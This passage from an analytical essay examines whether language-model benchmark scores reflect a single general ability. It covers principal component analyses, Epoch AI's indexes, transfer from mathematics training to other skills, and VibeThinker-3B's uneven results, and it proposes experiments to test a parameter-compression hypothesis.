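Epoch AI reports that the index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in it. Some correlation is expected because the index is built from those benchmarks. The range, from 0.46 to 0.96, is more informative because it shows that the index poorly captures how models rank on at least one benchmark. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number is an oversimplification and that developers can optimize a model for particular benchmarks without improving it more generally. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indexes for mathematics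 and software engineering.

### One ability or several

Principal component analysis can show how many numbers per model it takes to summarize a table of scores. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. If the first sum captures nearly all the variation, one number per model is enough to summarize the table.

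Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied it to 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. The first component captured 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 60% in tests of human intelligence. But the models range from Llama 2 to DeepSeek R1, so much of that 90% is probably just progress over time, as in the six-model example above. Krakauer makes a similar point, that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything.

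Krakauer therefore also looked at shorter periods, using four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models arrived in the last period, and Krakauer takes the fall in the first component's share to 64% as a sign that models are becoming more specialized. This is plausible because reasoning training improves some skills much more than others. But the evidence comes from only four models, and with four models and four tests, even random numbers would give the first component a share of roughly 60%. Krakauer does say that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

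Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second dimension in a larger set of newer tests. The first component captures about half of the variation in scores and has positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", is high for models that are good at operating a computer and completing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

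This second component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to fill in many missing scores from similar models, which could make the data look simpler than they are. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer who improves it improves the model everywhere. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark correlations would look much the same under either explanation. "Claudiness" is slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

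Other analyses find different numbers of abilities. The ADeLe Team cites one from 2023 that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another from the same year that found one. A version of the Epoch index that includes human test-takers has four. It separates abstract puzzles from scientific knowledge because ordinary people do well on the puzzles but score near chance on questions like GPQA's, while many models do the reverse. Only about 6% of its table of scores was filled in, so its builders had to add assumptions to get a single answer.

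The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement to the choice of models and tests. An ability that every model has, or that none has, creates no differences between them, so these methods can't detect it. If every model in a table writes fluent English, fluency won't appear as a factor, however important it is. Likewise, a table with five mathematics columns and no tests on long documents can't reveal a separate ability to read long documents.

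That seems right, and it means the number of factors depends as much on the table as on the models. The team's alternative is to define the 18 abilities in advance and measure each model on all of them. It used those profiles to predict which questions 15 models would get right on kinds of task that it hadn't used for fitting. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictions rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73 to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For NVIDIA's starting model, the figure was 76%. These predictions are useful but far from precise, even though they draw on much more information than a results table contains.

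Kearns raises a different problem, that the general factor may largely stand in for model size. Bigger models do better at nearly everything, so an analysis that ignores size finds one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects parameter count. Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which then influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and predictions for unfamiliar tests became more accurate.

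If Kearns is right, a high mathematics score is weaker evidence of general ability for a small reasoning model than for a large one. High scores have been a good sign partly because only large, well-trained models got them, which is no longer true once a model with 3 billion parameters gets the same score.

### Models trained on the tested skills

The correlations come from models as their developers happened to build them, so they don't show what happens to other skills when a developer deliberately improves one. Children with large vocabularies tend to be good readers, but a child who memorizes the word list for a vocabulary test doesn't become a better reader.

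In the example with models A, B and C, suppose A's developer trains it on problems like those in benchmark X, and its score on X rises from 50% to 88%. If that is A's only known score, its fitted ability rises from 0 to 2, and its predicted score on Y rises from 12% to 50%. If the training doesn't help on Y, A will still score 12% there, and the prediction will be 38 points too high.

Publishing the score on Y helps, but a single ability number still can't accurately describe a model that is so much better at one thing than at another. The best compromise is now an ability of about 1, which predicts 73% on X and 27% on Y. Both predictions are off by 15 points.

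VibeThinker-3B scores much lower on one benchmark, and much higher on another, than its mathematics results would suggest. It scores 91.4 on AIME 2025, and six of the reference models in its report score between 90 and 93. Those six average about 81 on GPQA Diamond, and VibeThinker-3B scores 11 points lower. The five with IFBench scores average about 59, and VibeThinker-3B scores 15 points higher. Its training on instructions probably explains the high IFBench score.

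A results table gives even less evidence about skills it has no column for. *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* notes that, according to the model card, Sina Weibo did not train the model for tool calling or agentic programming. Most general-purpose models with such high coding scores have had that training, so their results with tools are a poor guide to how well VibeThinker-3B would use them.

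### What mathematics training does for other skills

Researchers can measure this directly by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 math problems. They trained one on correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the other with reinforcement learning. Each row below except the last averages four tests.

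| Tests | Starting model | Written solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| IFEval alone | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.)

Both versions of the model, one trained on written solutions and the other with reinforcement learning, learned a lot of mathematics. But training on written solutions also damaged the skills that need little reasoning, lowering the model's IFEval score by 27 points, while reinforcement learning did not damage them. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate comparison of more than 20 published models, though those models also differ in many other ways.

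A likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. On IFEval prompts, the token probabilities of the reinforcement-learning version stayed very close to the starting model's, while those of the versions trained on written solutions moved much further away. When asked to write a resignation email, one of the versions trained on written solutions filled its response with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a mathematics problem.

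The positive transfer is harder to judge because much of the gain in other reasoning comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the untuned base model scored 10.7 and the reinforcement-learning version 65.4. The low starting score suggests that the base model often failed to answer in the expected form. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning gained 9.5 points and training on written solutions gained only 0.9.

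Huan and colleagues also summarize transfer in an index:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100$$

A value above zero means that other skills improved along with mathematics. But the size of the value is nearly meaningless, because one large relative gain can dominate the average. The highest value in the experiment, 741.5, belongs to a version trained on shorter written solutions, which learned the least mathematics of the three and got worse on two of the four other reasoning tests. Its ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of 548% that outweighed all its other results.

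These results seem to conflict with Hochlehnert and colleagues' view that training on written solutions generalizes better than reinforcement learning. But Hochlehnert and colleagues looked at newer mathematics exams, while Huan and colleagues looked at other subjects, so both could be right. Developers of small models often use the two methods one after the other, which makes the combined effect on an untested skill hard to predict.

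Transfer between subjects can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports experiments in which Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Its MATH-500 score rose by about 20 points whichever subject it trained on. Its science score improved less readily when it trained on other subjects, and its logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless it trained on those skills.

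This could mean that mathematical reasoning draws on everything else. A more mundane explanation is that almost any training teaches a base model to finish its answers properly, which raises its MATH-500 score. Other Qwen3 base models also showed signs of having memorized many MATH-500 problems. The puzzle result is more useful to someone reading a table without a logic column, because it suggests that a high mathematics score may be weak evidence of skill at logic.

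A newer experiment is more encouraging. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with the same reinforcement-learning recipe on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. They tested each version on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, the puzzle collection that NVIDIA used, with three attempts per problem.

| Training | Accuracy | Gain, in points |
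|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | — |
| Code | 59.0 | 2.9 |
| Mathematics | 62.3 | 6.3 |
| Games | 63.5 | 7.4 |

All three kinds of training helped on other kinds of problems. Creus Castanyer and colleagues emphasize that training on games helped more than training on mathematics. The lead is small, at 1.2 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0), and comes from one training run per subject. Reasoning Gym contains games, which may have favoured the version trained on them. The changes were inconclusive on MathArena's contests and on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs.

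NVIDIA's model gained almost 55 points from training directly on Reasoning Gym puzzles, compared with the 6 points gained from training on mathematics here. The starting models are very different, and much of NVIDIA's gain probably came from better formatting. Even so, the gap suggests that practising a skill directly improves it much more than training on something else does.

Other studies also find uneven transfer, but they differ on where it is strongest. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates mathematical bounds on accuracy for models trained in one of four subjects and tested in another. Nine of the 12 combinations came out better than the starting model. Mathematics training helped every other subject. Training on SQL, a database language, and testing on mathematics gave the worst result, which is hard to reconcile with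 the finding that any training improves MATH-500 by 20 points. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that training subjects differ greatly in how much they help the others, and proposes choosing what to train on next partly on that basis.

Mathematics training probably helps somewhat with other reasoning tasks, but a mathematics score doesn't show how much. A developer who wants to claim general improvement needs to test skills the model wasn't trained on, and ideally choose them before seeing any results.

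### Whether reasoning needs fewer parameters than knowledge

Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain VibeThinker-3B's uneven scores. In their view, reasoning about checkable problems consists of a limited set of reusable operations, such as searching for a solution, checking constraints and correcting errors, which a small network can hold. Knowledge, they argue, consists of a huge number of separate facts, and storing more of them takes more parameters.

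*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that VibeThinker-1.5B beat much larger non-reasoning models in contest mathematics but scored 20 to 40 points below the leading models on GPQA. The paper suggests that small models may be inherently limited in general knowledge.

The hypothesis is plausible, since facts surely take up space. But the evidence so far is weak, because Xu and colleagues never varied size while holding training constant. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 46.7 on GPQA Diamond and VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2. The newer model has twice as many parameters, but the team also improved the training data and extended reinforcement learning to more subjects. Either the larger size or the changes in training could account for the gain.

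A simpler explanation for the uneven scores is that the model is best at what its developers trained it on most. Mathematics and code have plenty of problems with checkable answers, so the developers concentrated training on them. That focus would produce the same pattern even if facts and reasoning needed equal space.

OJBench also fits the hypothesis poorly. Its programming problems are just as checkable as LiveCodeBench's and shouldn't require many more facts. Yet VibeThinker-3B trails the best model by 20 points on OJBench, almost as much as the 22 points on GPQA Diamond. Perhaps hard reasoning needs parameters too, and scores on the easier contests are too close to the maximum to show it.

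Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Vary the size alone.** Apply one training recipe to models of, say, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters from the same family. If the hypothesis is right, scores on new reasoning problems should level off early, while scores on open factual questions keep rising.
- **Supply the facts.** Give the small and large models the relevant background with each GPQA question, without giving away the answer. If missing knowledge causes the gap, most of it should close.
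- **Train on knowledge.** Put as much effort into teaching a small model science as Sina Weibo put into mathematics. If its GPQA Diamond score then catches up with much larger models, size was not the obstacle.
- **Use problems that need few facts.** General365 would do, since its problems also have definite answers.

Running VibeThinker-3B on General365 would be the easiest check, because both are public. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 54.9% on General365 and leads VibeThinker-3B by 12 points on GPQA Diamond. If VibeThinker-3B also scored close to 55% on General365, that would support the hypothesis that it trails on GPQA Diamond because it lacks specialist facts. If it scored in the low 40s or worse, that explanation would be very unlikely.
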